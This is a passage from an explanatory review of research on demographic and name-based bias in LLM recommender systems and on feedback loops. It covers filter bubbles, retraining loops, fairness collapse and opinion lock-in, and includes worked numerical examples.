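The table has no row for a fine-tuned Llama 2 without any fairness method, or for the original model, so it doesn't show how much unfairness the method removed. It also has no row for names picked at random, which might have worked just as well. If they had, the first stage would be unnecessary. Xu and colleagues also don't say whether they tested the model on names it had not seen in training.

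They conclude that the fine-tuned model finds it difficult to infer a user's group from a name. But the model may still infer the group and no longer use it in rankings, which would also lower U. This is at least plausible, because in the experiments on Gemma the model still recognised names after its job stereotypes had weakened. Training a probe on the fine-tuned model's activity would help to show whether it still infers the group. Neither outcome would show where the association came from, because fine-tuning can override an association whatever its origin.

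### When the model doesn't know whose post it is

Hiding identity may not be enough if the rest of the text differs between groups. The best evidence for this concerns the people who wrote the ranked items (item-side fairness), not the users who receive the ranking. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had stated their gender, age, race, politics and five other attributes in a survey. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each selected the top 10 from pools of 100 posts. The prompt contained no information about a reader.

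The models favoured some groups even when they saw only the text of the posts. The share of posts by authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among selected posts than among rejected ones. The share was 2.7 points lower for authors aged 25 to 34 and, depending on the model, 1.6 to 2.7 points lower for Black authors. It was higher for authors on the political left and right, and lower for those in the centre.

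A preference for certain topics can produce such a skew by itself. Under the plain instruction "Rank these posts", the share of news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among selected posts than among rejected ones. Since 34.7% of all posts were on this topic, a news post had about a 17% chance of being selected and any other post about 6%. News made up 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors but only 15.3% of those by authors aged 18 to 24. If selection had depended only on topic, a post by one of the oldest authors would have had an 11.5% chance of being selected, compared with 7.9% for a post by one of the youngest.

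Pagan and colleagues estimated how much of the skew the posts' content explains. They found 78 statistically significant associations between a model's choices and a group of authors. After they controlled for topic, length, sentiment and other features of the text, the median association shrank by 32.8%, 25 associations were no longer significant, and three changed direction. Claude's preference for men, for example, fell from about 11% higher odds of selection to 4%.

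This analysis is descriptive, so it doesn't establish that the content caused a third of the skew. The rest could come from unmeasured aspects of style or from the models' inferences about the author. When the researchers asked for such inferences directly, GPT-4o mini and Gemini declined for at least 76% of posts. Claude usually answered, but its 79% accuracy for race was no better than always guessing "white", and it recognised only 17% of Black authors. These results don't rule out an internal estimate, because direct questions also revealed almost nothing in the conversations about miso soup.

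Adding the authors' follower counts and the posts' likes and retweets generally widened the gaps. Adding the authors' demographics to those figures changed little. The researchers never added demographics to the text alone, so identity might matter more when the model has no popularity figures.

The mechanism carries over to named users. A model that responds to what people read can treat men and women differently even if the site deletes their names. The sizes and directions of the skews don't carry over, and neither does the small effect of disclosure. Choosing posts for a general audience doesn't particularly call for considering the author's race, whereas a model ranking news for Sophie is instructed to tailor its choices to her. In the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, users who stated their race and asked chatbots to consider it got very different recommendations.

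### How the instruction changes the skew

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit by an overlapping team, tested how much such skews depend on the instruction. Three models from the same companies selected posts from Twitter, Bluesky and Reddit under six instructions, which asked for popular, engaging or informative posts, among others. The paper reports 540,000 recommendations, but by its own description that is the number of posts the models were shown, and they selected a tenth of them, or 54,000.

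Changing the instruction affected the content of the selected posts much more than who had written them. The models' preference for longer words varied 16-fold in strength between instructions, about four times as much as their political skew. On average, the share of left-leaning authors was 9 percentage points higher among selected posts than in the pool. The researchers conclude that prompts are not enough to correct demographic skews.

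In the audit's own figures, prompts appear to have a larger effect than the paper claims. Asking for popular posts almost eliminated the advantage of left-leaning authors, while asking for thought-provoking ones raised it to about 17 percentage points. (The paper prints this as 0.167 percentage points, apparently a fraction with the wrong unit.) Two small language models inferred authors' politics from their profiles and posts, but they reached no answer for 36.6% of authors. The models that selected the posts could also have been responding to the same wording that made an author look left-leaning.

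The November study avoids this problem because the people who wrote the posts had described themselves, and the instruction given to the models still made a large difference. Men had an advantage of 11.5 points when the models were asked for thought-provoking posts, but none when they were asked for popular ones. GPT-4o mini favoured women by 6.6 points under one instruction and men by 7.3 under the other. No instruction removed every skew, and reducing one skew sometimes left another unchanged.

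Leaving out the objective doesn't give a neutral result either. Of the six instructions in the audit, "Rank these posts" produced the second-strongest preference for polarizing content, ahead of the request for posts likely to get the most likes, shares and comments.

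## Repeated rounds of recommendation and clicking

Once a news site adds Sophie's clicks to the browsing history in her prompt, a small difference between her first list of recommendations and Jack's could grow over many visits, or her clicks could correct it. Apparently only Xu and colleagues have tested this with names, and their result is hard to explain.

### Feedback loops, filter bubbles and echo chambers

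In a feedback loop, recommendations influence what a user does, and those actions become the input for the next recommendations. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between "filter bubble" and "echo chamber", terms that people often use interchangeably for the result. A filter bubble is a limited selection of content that the system shows a user. In an echo chamber, repeated exposure to something raises or lowers the user's interest in it.

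If a site shows Jack almost nothing but politics, he is in a filter bubble, even if he would happily read about art. If those stories have made him more interested in politics, he is also in an echo chamber. When he switches to a site with a varied front page, he is no longer in the filter bubble, but he is still more interested in politics than he was before.

A feedback loop can run without any change to the model's weights, because the history in the prompt changes each round. *EchoTrace* (2026), a study of LLM recommenders, points out that items the model suggested can become mixed with items the user actually consumed. Retraining a model on such data is a separate process that can also affect other users.

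### Art news that switched sides

In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, the model ranks news for a user with a given name and browsing history. The simulated user always clicks the first story, and that story goes into the history for the next round. The researchers justify always choosing the first story with earlier findings that people tend to view items near the top. Their description could also mean that the clicked story replaces the old history, in which case a single click would outweigh everything the user had read before.

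Over the rounds, the model came to recommend more art and education news to users with men's names than to users with women's names. Xu and colleagues conclude that name effects could trap men and women in separate information bubbles. They show the change in a chart but don't give its size or the number of rounds in the text.

The direction is surprising because the same study found that women's names received more art news in a single round. If the loop had simply amplified that difference, it would have grown, but it disappeared and then reversed.

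One possible cause is that the topic measure covers the whole list, while the simulated user clicks only on the first story. For example, women's lists might contain a health story followed by two art stories, while men's lists might contain an art story followed by two politics stories. Women would be shown more art in the first round, but only men would click on it, so men's histories would fill up with art.

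The supply of stories could also cause a reversal. If each user has a fixed set of candidate stories and the simulation removes the ones they click on, the users who get art stories first will also run out of them first. Xu and colleagues don't explain where the candidates for each round come from.

Their measure also doesn't show whether anyone is in a filter bubble. For each topic, they compare the men's share S_m with the women's share S_f by converting them with softmax, which gives the men's curve the value

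1 / (1 + exp(S_f − S_m))

If art news made up 20% of men's recommendations and 12% of women's, the men's curve would be at 0.52. Its maximum is 0.73, so a curve that looks almost flat can represent a substantial gap. The value only compares the two groups, so it could rise for men even while both groups' lists became more varied. The experiment also can't show an echo chamber, because the simulated users have no interests that could change.

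### Ten rounds for Jack and Sophie

A simple example shows how much the result depends on the clicking rule. Jack and Sophie each start with two politics stories and two arts stories in their history. The system scores each topic by its share of the user's history, then adds 0.05 to the topic it associates with the user's name, which is politics for Jack and arts for Sophie.

In the first round, Jack's scores are 0.55 for politics and 0.50 for arts, so politics comes first. He clicks on it, and its share of his history rises to three fifths. If he and Sophie always click on their top topic, after ten rounds politics makes up 12 of the 14 stories in his history (86%) and two of the 14 in hers (14%).

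The size of the bonus hardly matters here. A bonus of 0.001 would lead to the same 86%, because it only has to break a tie in the first round. Deleting the name after that round would make no difference, because Jack's history would already favour politics by three to two and the loop would continue. A site that removes names from its prompts may therefore keep the differences that names have already caused in users' histories.

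A clear preference in the history overrides the name. If Jack starts with three arts stories and one politics story, arts scores 0.75 and politics 0.30. After ten rounds his history is 93% arts, as Sophie's would be if she started with the same stories. The name decides the outcome only for users who start with a balanced history. If every starting story were equally likely to be about politics or arts, 37.5% of users would start with a balanced history, and the average gap between the two names would be 27 percentage points instead of 71.

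Real users don't always click on the top item. Suppose that 60% of clicks go to the top topic and 40% to the other one. If politics stayed on top for Jack in all ten rounds, he would add six politics stories and four arts stories on average, which gives expected politics shares of 57% for him and 43% for Sophie. But if the system reranks after every click, arts moves to the top as soon as Jack's history contains more arts stories than politics stories, and the expected shares are only about 53% and 47%.

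| Clicks on the top topic | Name in the prompt | Politics, Jack | Politics, Sophie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Every round | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 100% | First round only | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 60%, order never changes | Every round | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| 60%, reranked after each click | Every round | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 60%, reranked after each click | First round only | 51.4% | 48.6% |

In the last row, the system breaks ties at random after the name is removed. More than half of the gap between Jack and Sophie remains, though the original gap was small.

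Individual histories still become lopsided at a 60% click rate. With reranking, the leading topic makes up 63% of the average user's history after ten rounds. Among users called Jack, 53% end up with more politics, 35% with more arts and 12% with equal numbers. The average history would be just as lopsided if the system never saw a name and broke ties at random. In this example, repeated recommendation and clicking causes most of the narrowing, and the name only makes one topic more likely to lead.

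A loop can also magnify differences that are due to chance. If two groups of 300 users without names start with balanced histories and always click on the top topic, and the system breaks ties at random, the groups' politics shares will differ by an average of 0.7 percentage points after one round and 2.3 points after ten. Xu and colleagues don't report a multi-round run without names, which would have shown how much drift to expect from chance alone.

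*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) uses a more realistic clicking rule. A simulated user chooses from the recommended list with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently from a set of candidates. With two topics and a user who has no preference between them, an adoption rate of 20% is enough to produce a 60% click rate for the top topic. The user takes the recommended topic 20% of the time and picks it half the time otherwise, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

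Users with a clear preference can escape the loop. Suppose Jack would choose arts 70% of the time on his own, but politics is ranked first. With an adoption rate of η, he clicks on arts with probability 0.7 × (1 − η). If η is below about 29%, this probability is greater than one half, so his history will gradually move toward arts. At higher adoption rates, politics can stay first even though he prefers arts.

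### When a loop runs away

Jiang and colleagues worked out mathematically when a user's interests move ever further from where they started. They represent the user's interest in item a at time t by a number μ_t(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. The total change in the user's interests is

D_t = √( Σ_a (μ_t(a) − μ_0(a))² )

They call the interests weakly degenerate if D_t exceeds every limit at some point, even if it falls again later. The interests are strongly degenerate if D_t goes to infinity. If the system keeps showing an item forever, interest in it becomes strongly degenerate under these conditions:

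- Above some level of interest, there is always a chance that interest will rise further, and below that level there is always a chance that it will fall further.
- The change in a single step has a fixed maximum.
- When interest is high enough, it rises by more than some fixed amount per step on average, and when it is low enough, it falls by more than that amount.

The simplest version of the model is μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b, where μ_t is the user's interest at step t. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially from almost any starting point. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten steps. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. With k = −0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 falls to 0.35 after ten steps and continues towards zero. A runaway echo chamber therefore requires a user whose interest in a topic makes them more interested in it, so someone who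 gets bored with politics after reading a lot of it will not end up in one.

The lead of politics stories over arts stories in Jack's history behaves similarly. At a 60% click rate, the top topic gains an average of 0.2 stories per round on the other. The lead of whichever topic stays on top will eventually exceed any limit, but that topic will still get only 60% of new clicks. A loop can therefore be degenerate in the mathematical sense and still leave the user with a fairly mixed history.

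Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user and a system that showed 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The user's interest in an item determined the chance of a click, which was 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1. Clicking changed the interest by δ, and not clicking changed it by −δ. Each item had its own fixed δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01.

In this simulation, interest must run away only for items with a positive δ, not for every item as the paper states. If δ is negative, a click makes the user less interested and not clicking makes the user more interested, so interest tends to return to zero. About half of the items should have a negative δ, and these don't meet the condition for strong degeneracy.

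The items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most, except when the system chose items at random. A system that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the favourites moved those interests away from their starting values faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks. Adding a little random noise to this system sped up the drift, because it helped the system find items that clicks reinforced more strongly. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

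In this simulation, each click changes interest in an item by at most 0.01, so it takes at least 100 clicks for interest to rise from 0 to 1. The results therefore describe long use of a site and have little bearing on the first ten visits.

To keep any item from coming up forever, Jiang and colleagues favour continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items. An "item" in their model can also be a category, so a news site's daily supply of new stories does not necessarily solve the problem. If Jack's growing interest is in politics rather than one particular story, new politics stories will only reinforce it.

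The model has a single user and no names or demographics. A name could affect the result by influencing which items the user sees first, but the theorem wouldn't show how often it would do so.

### Simulated shoppers and viewers

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the name-driven loop. Newer simulations use LLMs to play the users, so the choices can be more lifelike than always clicking the first item, but none of those described here varies users' names.

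In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. A generative recommender represents each product as a short sequence of codes and recommends a product by generating its codes. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, simulated 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, a simulated customer saw five products and had to choose one.

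The recommendations generally covered fewer product categories as the rounds went on, but they usually narrowed more slowly under the generative systems. Customers' lists also overlapped less under those systems. For office products, the average Jaccard similarity between two customers' lists after 15 rounds was 0.223 for SASRec, 0.138 for Mamba4Rec, 0.108 for TIGER and 0.064 for OneRec. Out of five products, two customers shared roughly 1.8 with SASRec and 0.6 with OneRec. For toys, however, OneRec had the highest overlap of the four (0.057), so the advantage of generative systems depends on the dataset and the model.

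Codes based on customers' purchase patterns led to more narrowing than codes based on product descriptions. The researchers suspect that purchase patterns bias the codes toward popular items.

Yang, Sun and colleagues didn't vary names or demographics, and the recommenders received only purchase histories. They also retrained every recommender after each round, so the results combine the effects of longer histories and changed weights. The customers had to choose one of the five products, so even a poor list added one of its items to the history.

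*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a short-video app with 20 users played by a language model. The users' profiles varied in age, gender, type of city and phone price. Users saw five videos per round and could like, skip or dislike each one. The researchers retrained a conventional recommender on this feedback. In the analysis of demographics, they also gave it each user's gender, type of city and phone price.

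The variety of videos fell sharply in the first few rounds. It then partly recovered when the profiles described users' motives for watching, such as escapism, but stayed low when the profiles described users' personalities. Differences between demographic groups were small. Age and phone price mattered most, and women saw slightly more varied videos than men.

With only 20 users, a slight difference between men and women could easily be due to chance. It could also come from the simulated users instead of the recommender. One simulated user skipped a video about a cheap phone because its profile said it was willing to spend 2,000 to 3,000 yuan. A language model told to play a woman may likewise choose what it associates with women, and the recommender would then learn stereotypes from those choices even if it had none of its own.

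The study's test for filter bubbles has a separate flaw. It counts users as being in a bubble if they saw fewer categories than the median user in that round. By that definition, at most half of the users can be in a bubble, however narrow their lists are, and some users usually will be, even if everyone's lists are becoming more varied. The direct measures of variety are more reliable.

One of the study's experiments is relevant to names because it changed only the first round of recommendations. By default, half of the videos in that round matched interests listed in the user's profile. Variety at the end was highest when all of them matched, but it was also well above the default level when none or a quarter did. The first round may therefore have lasting effects, though such an irregular pattern among 20 users could also be noise.

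### How closely a list follows a real viewing history

A loop can form only if the ranking follows the user's history. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) measured this step in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, using 9,848 short sessions formed from the YouTube viewing histories of 97 American adults. For each session, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8 received summaries of ten videos the person had watched and reranked the 30 videos that YouTube had suggested next.

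The main analysis covers people who had been watching right-leaning videos. In YouTube's own order, a right-leaning suggestion ranked above another suggestion 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. When a language model reranked the list to suit the user's history, this rose to 59% to 71%, depending on the model. A simpler method that ranked videos by how similar their text was to the history reached 69%, so the effect doesn't require a model to reason about the user's politics.

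Two of the models also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list. These videos' weighted share of the top five positions rose from 20% in YouTube's order to 35%. For GPT-5.6 Sol the share was 27%, which was not a statistically significant increase. These shares are approximate, because human raters agreed with the automatic classifier on only 62% of the videos it flagged as conspiratorial or extreme in a validation sample.

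The researchers then told the models to broaden the range of viewpoints and demote extreme content. The share fell to between 10% and 15%, below YouTube's level. The lists matched users' recent viewing less closely than they had under the plain instruction, but at least as closely as YouTube's order did. An instruction can therefore weaken the link between viewing history and recommendations that a loop depends on.

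Nobody saw the reranked lists, and each new history came from what the person had really watched, so this was not a closed loop. The researchers also did not vary names or demographics. The study therefore shows how strongly a person's history can affect a list, but not how much influence a name would have relative to that history.

When two candidate videos differed in both topic and political leaning, the models' choices depended on the subject. For abortion and immigration, they mostly chose videos on the same topic, even from the opposing side. For elections, they gave more weight to political leaning, although the prompt didn't mention it. A history of political news could therefore lead a model to recommend more news on the same subjects or more from the same side, which would create different kinds of filter bubble.

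### Bias over the course of a conversation

Chatbots have another kind of loop, because each answer stays in the conversation and can affect the next one. Some researchers assume that bias builds up this way. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) defines multi-turn bias as bias that accumulates or returns during a conversation, and measures the share of biased responses at each turn.

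In all six models that Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) tested in *DyMT-ESB*, the share of biased answers rose and fell over ten turns without a consistent trend. GPT-4o-mini played a user asking about 240 stereotypes, such as that women are emotional. Each new question responded to the previous answer but could not state the stereotype outright. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether the answers endorsed or reinforced the stereotype.

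The share of conversations with at least one biased answer rose by 8 to 11 percentage points between the fifth and tenth turns. This share can only rise or stay the same as a conversation continues, and even a constant 3% risk per turn would raise it from 14% after five turns to 26% after ten. In 5% to 10% of conversations, bias returned after an unbiased answer. A test that stops after one or two turns could therefore miss this recurring bias, even though later turns are not more biased on average.

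The study varied the group that the stereotype was about, not the user's name or identity. It also collected opinions and explanations instead of rankings. In a conversation, an unbiased answer can easily follow a biased one, whereas a click on a news site stays in the history and continues to affect recommendations.

*Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) varied the age, gender and accent of users' voices. Differences between groups were larger for recommendations than for decisions. Its results for repeated rounds cover only decisions, so they don't show whether differences in recommendations grow over repeated rounds.

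### Learning a user's taste from ratings

A user's choices can correct a wrong guess based on a name if the model learns from them properly. A model that learns too little from them will keep relying on the name, although ten clicks should normally outweigh it. Models can also give too much weight to a few early clicks and treat chance choices as lasting preferences.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven open models learn from a sequence of film ratings. The researchers defined four types of user from real rating data and told the models how each type rated each film on average. The models then saw 50 ratings by a new user, one at a time, and had to estimate the user's type and predict the user's rating of another film. The researchers replaced titles and genres with neutral labels so the models couldn't rely on what they already knew about films.

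The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from the ideal Bayesian answer, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100:

| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for predicted rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at recognising the type of user but worse at predicting the probabilities of different ratings. Comparing the models with the ideal answer is slightly unfair to all of them, because that answer used the full range of ratings that each type gave, while the models had only the averages. Telling a model to assume that the user was the type it had ranked most likely improved some predictions, which suggests that it had not been fully using its own estimate.

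A likely reason for the poor predictions is overconfidence, which the same study found in a simpler test with biased coins. Someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees eight heads in ten flips should put the chance of heads next at 75%. Small models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0% or 100%. An overconfident model could still rank films well, because a ranking depends only on their order. But if it treated Jack's first few clicks on politics as near-certain proof of his taste, later clicks on arts would take longer to change his list.

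In a real loop, a click is also weaker evidence of taste than it looks. Samanta and colleagues showed films in a fixed order that didn't depend on the model's predictions, and they used no names or demographics. On a news site, the model chooses what Jack sees first, so his click partly reflects the story's position. Suppose he clicks on the top story 20% of the time regardless of taste. If it is about politics, a politics fan who otherwise chooses politics 70% of the time has a 76% chance of clicking on it, and an arts fan who otherwise chooses politics 30% of the time has a 44% chance. The click then multiplies the odds that Jack is a politics fan rather than an arts fan by 1.7, compared with 2.3 if position had no influence. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, everyone clicks on the first story, so a click gives no information about taste.

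## Loops across many users and retrained models

The simulation by Xu and colleagues changed only the history in a user's prompt. An operator can also train its next model on what users clicked, and a difference between the recommendations Jack and Sophie get could then affect everyone who joins the site later. No one appears to have published a test of this larger loop with names. The closest studies examine gender or other groups using photographs, biographies or guessed user profiles. Most of the research in this section measures other things, such as the popularity of items or people's political opinions.

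### From one model's lists to the next model's data

Suppose a model ranks political stories slightly higher for men's names than for women's, so users called Jack click on more of them. The site logs these clicks, and when the operator trains a new model on the log, many of the examples pair a man's name with politics. The log doesn't record whether Jack clicked because he likes politics or because the story was ranked higher, so the new model learns the old model's skew as if it were a preference of men.

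Skewed recommendations can also affect later models through writing, though more slowly. People post about what they read, so men who see more politics will probably write more about it, and developers may later collect those posts for pretraining. AI-written articles and biographies can carry a skew into the next corpus even if no one clicks on anything.

A name-based skew can grow in this way only if several conditions hold:

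- Users follow the recommendations often enough to change the log.
- The training data keep the users' names, or something else that reveals their group.
- The skew survives the operator's filtering and post-training.
- Choices that users make independently don't dilute it.

If the operator deletes the names before training, the new model can still learn from the log that people who read politics want more of it, but not that people called Jack want more politics.

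A simple formula combines these conditions. Let g_t be the gap between men's and women's names in the share of politics that model t recommends. Then

g_{t+1} = a × [m × g_t + (1 − m) × h]

where m is the share of clicks in the training data that merely follow the recommendations, and h is the gap in the choices users make independently. The factor a measures how strongly the next model reproduces the gap in its data. Deleting names or training against bias lowers a, while a tendency to exaggerate patterns raises it above 1. The table starts with a gap of 10 percentage points and assumes that users' own choices differ by 4.

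| Clicks that follow recommendations (m) | Reproduction (a) | Gap after five new models | Gap in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 12.6 | 24 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 17.5 | grows until it hits a ceiling |

If each model copies its data exactly (a = 1), the gap falls to the users' own gap of 4 points, as long as some of their choices are independent. The gap stays above 4 points only if the models exaggerate the gap in their data (a > 1), and it grows without limit only if a × m is greater than 1.

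In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) reached a similar conclusion for models trained on earlier models' outputs. Loops are more stable if people label more of the data and if the models are calibrated, meaning here that their outputs are about as biased as their training data. How much a bias grows is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

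Always ranking the likelier topic first can greatly exaggerate a difference between two groups if they favor different topics, or erase it if they favor the same one. If men choose politics over arts 55% of the time and women 45%, a model that samples from these shares reproduces the 10-point gap. A model that always puts the likelier topic first shows politics first to every man and no woman, a gap of 100 points. But if the shares are 45% for men and 35% for women, the same rule puts arts first for everyone and the gap disappears.

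### Popular items and guessed profiles

*EchoTrace* simulates a retraining loop with records of films, books and local businesses. It divides the later part of each record into five periods. In each period, the system recommends as many items to each user as that user actually consumed. The simulation then treats every recommendation as consumed and retrains the system on the result, so m in the formula above would be 100% for the new data.

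The researchers tested three systems in which a language model has a different job:

- GPT-4o writes profiles of users and items, including guesses at a user's age and gender.
- GPT-4o invents choices for items that nobody has used yet, by deciding which of two such items a user would prefer.
- OPT-6.7B, an older open model, produces the recommendations itself.

From the first period, the first two systems recommended items that were more popular than those users had chosen. The third kept the popularity of its recommendations about level or slightly reduced it, possibly because it sometimes made up items. Depending on the dataset, 4% to 13% of the items it recommended didn't exist. Over the five periods, the popularity gap (the average popularity of the recommended items minus that of the items users had consumed) generally grew.

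OPT-6.7B and LightGCN, a conventional recommender, both represent each user as a vector. With OPT-6.7B, the distance between two groups of film viewers rose from 3.73 to 9.29, while LightGCN's groups separated much less or not at all. The researchers formed the groups from the final vectors and then looked back at the earlier distances, which makes growing separation more likely to appear, although they did the same for LightGCN. The greater distance also had little visible effect on users. The OPT-6.7B groups had almost the same tastes in genre and received recommendations for about equally popular items.

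The researchers also checked which item in a user's history received the most attention, meaning the weight a model gives to each part of its input. For 86% to 92% of users, it was an item the system had recommended earlier. When they replaced half of the recommended items with ones the user had really consumed, the share fell to between 45% and 65%. They interpret this as a model relying on its own earlier output. But the recommended items were also the most recent, so a model that gave the most attention to recent items would produce much the same figures. Including real choices also helped the system find 24% more of the items users went on to consume by the fifth period, whereas without them it found up to 6% fewer.

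The paper's only demographic result comes from GPT-4o's guesses about users. GPT-4o labelled 85.9% of film viewers as men in the first period and 86.8% in the last. Among book readers, the share labelled as men fell from 12.4% to 11.9%. Both changes widened an existing imbalance by less than one percentage point. About a quarter of its gender guesses for film viewers were wrong, and it labelled many viewers as "film critics", an occupation that doesn't occur in the data. The film records include users' real gender, but the paper doesn't compare how recommendations to men and women changed.

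### Faces and biographies that models made

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) examines what happens to demographic groups when models train on generated data. The researchers trained long sequences of image models, each on its predecessor's output. In one experiment with photographs of celebrities' faces, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared completely from the data. The harm was smaller when the researchers selected each batch of training data to represent all groups.

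In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a similar test with text. They trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained it on those, for five rounds. In one version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

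After each round, the model had to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician, for real people. The table shows how much its accuracy differed between men and women, in percentage points. Each figure is an average across professions that gives more weight to large gaps.

| Further rounds of training | Human text only | Completed biographies | Whole biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
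| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The column for human text is the control, and it shows that repeated training alone didn't widen the gap. With completed biographies, the gap grew by almost half, even though nearly half of their text was still human. For nurses it grew from 9 to 43 points, as the model increasingly failed to recognise male nurses. The gap still grew when every round started from the same earlier model instead of the latest one, and was about 18 or 19 points in the fifth round.

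With whole biographies, the gap rose and then fell almost to where it had started. The fall is probably not a recovery, because the model may have lost the associations behind the bias as it lost other abilities. By the fifth round, it scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

Other results are less consistent than the phrase "fairness collapse" suggests. The gap for physicians went from 15 points to 29, 15, 5, 44 and 12 in successive rounds, so chance must affect the results for single professions. The paper gives no error ranges. On a test that pairs stereotyped sentences about gender with other sentences, the model that completed biographies preferred the stereotype slightly less often at the end (55.6%) than at the start (57.8%), but its score on another bias test doubled.

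This is the best evidence so far that a link between gender and a topic can strengthen when a language model trains on its own text. But Proskurina and colleagues didn't test first names or recommendations, and they did no filtering or post-training between rounds.

### When everyone consults the same model

A loop through millions of users might also make them more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one LLM and N − 1 users who all estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and also consults the LLM, giving its estimate a weight λ₂. The LLM forms its own estimate from the users' estimates, giving each a weight λ₁.

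Everyone in this model treats the others' opinions as independent evidence, so they count the same evidence again and again. Confidence passes from the LLM to each user with strength λ₂ and returns from N − 1 users with strength λ₁. Each round trip multiplies it by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product is greater than 1, old evidence comes back stronger each time and new measurements can't outweigh it, so the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 users, this happens even when the weights are just above 0.1.

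The theorem shows only that the group won't settle on exactly the right value, not how wrong it will be. The effect of N also depends on an assumption about how much the LLM trusts each user. If the LLM divides a fixed amount of trust c among its users, then λ₁ = c/(N − 1) and the product is c × λ₂, regardless of the number of users.

In a simulation, GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum. It also played an authority that read all their opinions and announced a summary. Over 200 rounds, opinions on each of four topics converged near one end of the scale. Some convergence was almost certain, because the instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. It is more surprising that the opinions converged near an extreme. The simulation involved no retraining, because the authority read the opinions in its prompt.

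Qiu and colleagues then examined about 838,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly ideas about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. A separate analysis of the most active users found that variety declined after new versions on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

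The researchers rightly call this evidence early-stage, because a new version may attract different uses, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its training data came from conversations that earlier versions had influenced. The study also doesn't compare demographic groups. If everyone converged on the same ideas, Jack's and Sophie's reading would become more similar. A model could make their reading differ more only by giving them different answers.

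### Do people take on a system's bias?

All these loops require people to pass on at least part of what a model gives them. Glickman and Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In one experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

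The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. This amplified a bias of 3 points to 15 because the answers were noisy. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points, but when they were random apart from that bias, it called every group sad because "sad" was always the slightly better guess. News clicks are noisy too, so a system that learns from them could exaggerate a small difference between groups in the same way.

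A new set of participants then made their own judgements and saw the network's answer after each one. Before this, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with the network, they chose "more sad" in an average of 56.3% of the answers they gave before seeing its answer, and in 61.4% in the last block. People who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased.

This is good evidence that people can learn a bias from a machine within one session. But the task has a right answer that people can barely see, so they have good reason to trust a machine, whereas Jack can tell for himself whether a story bores him. The researchers also found effects on social judgements, and one of the systems they used was a popular image generator. They didn't test whether a system that treats users differently by name makes those users' tastes diverge.

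### Slanted recommendations and real viewers

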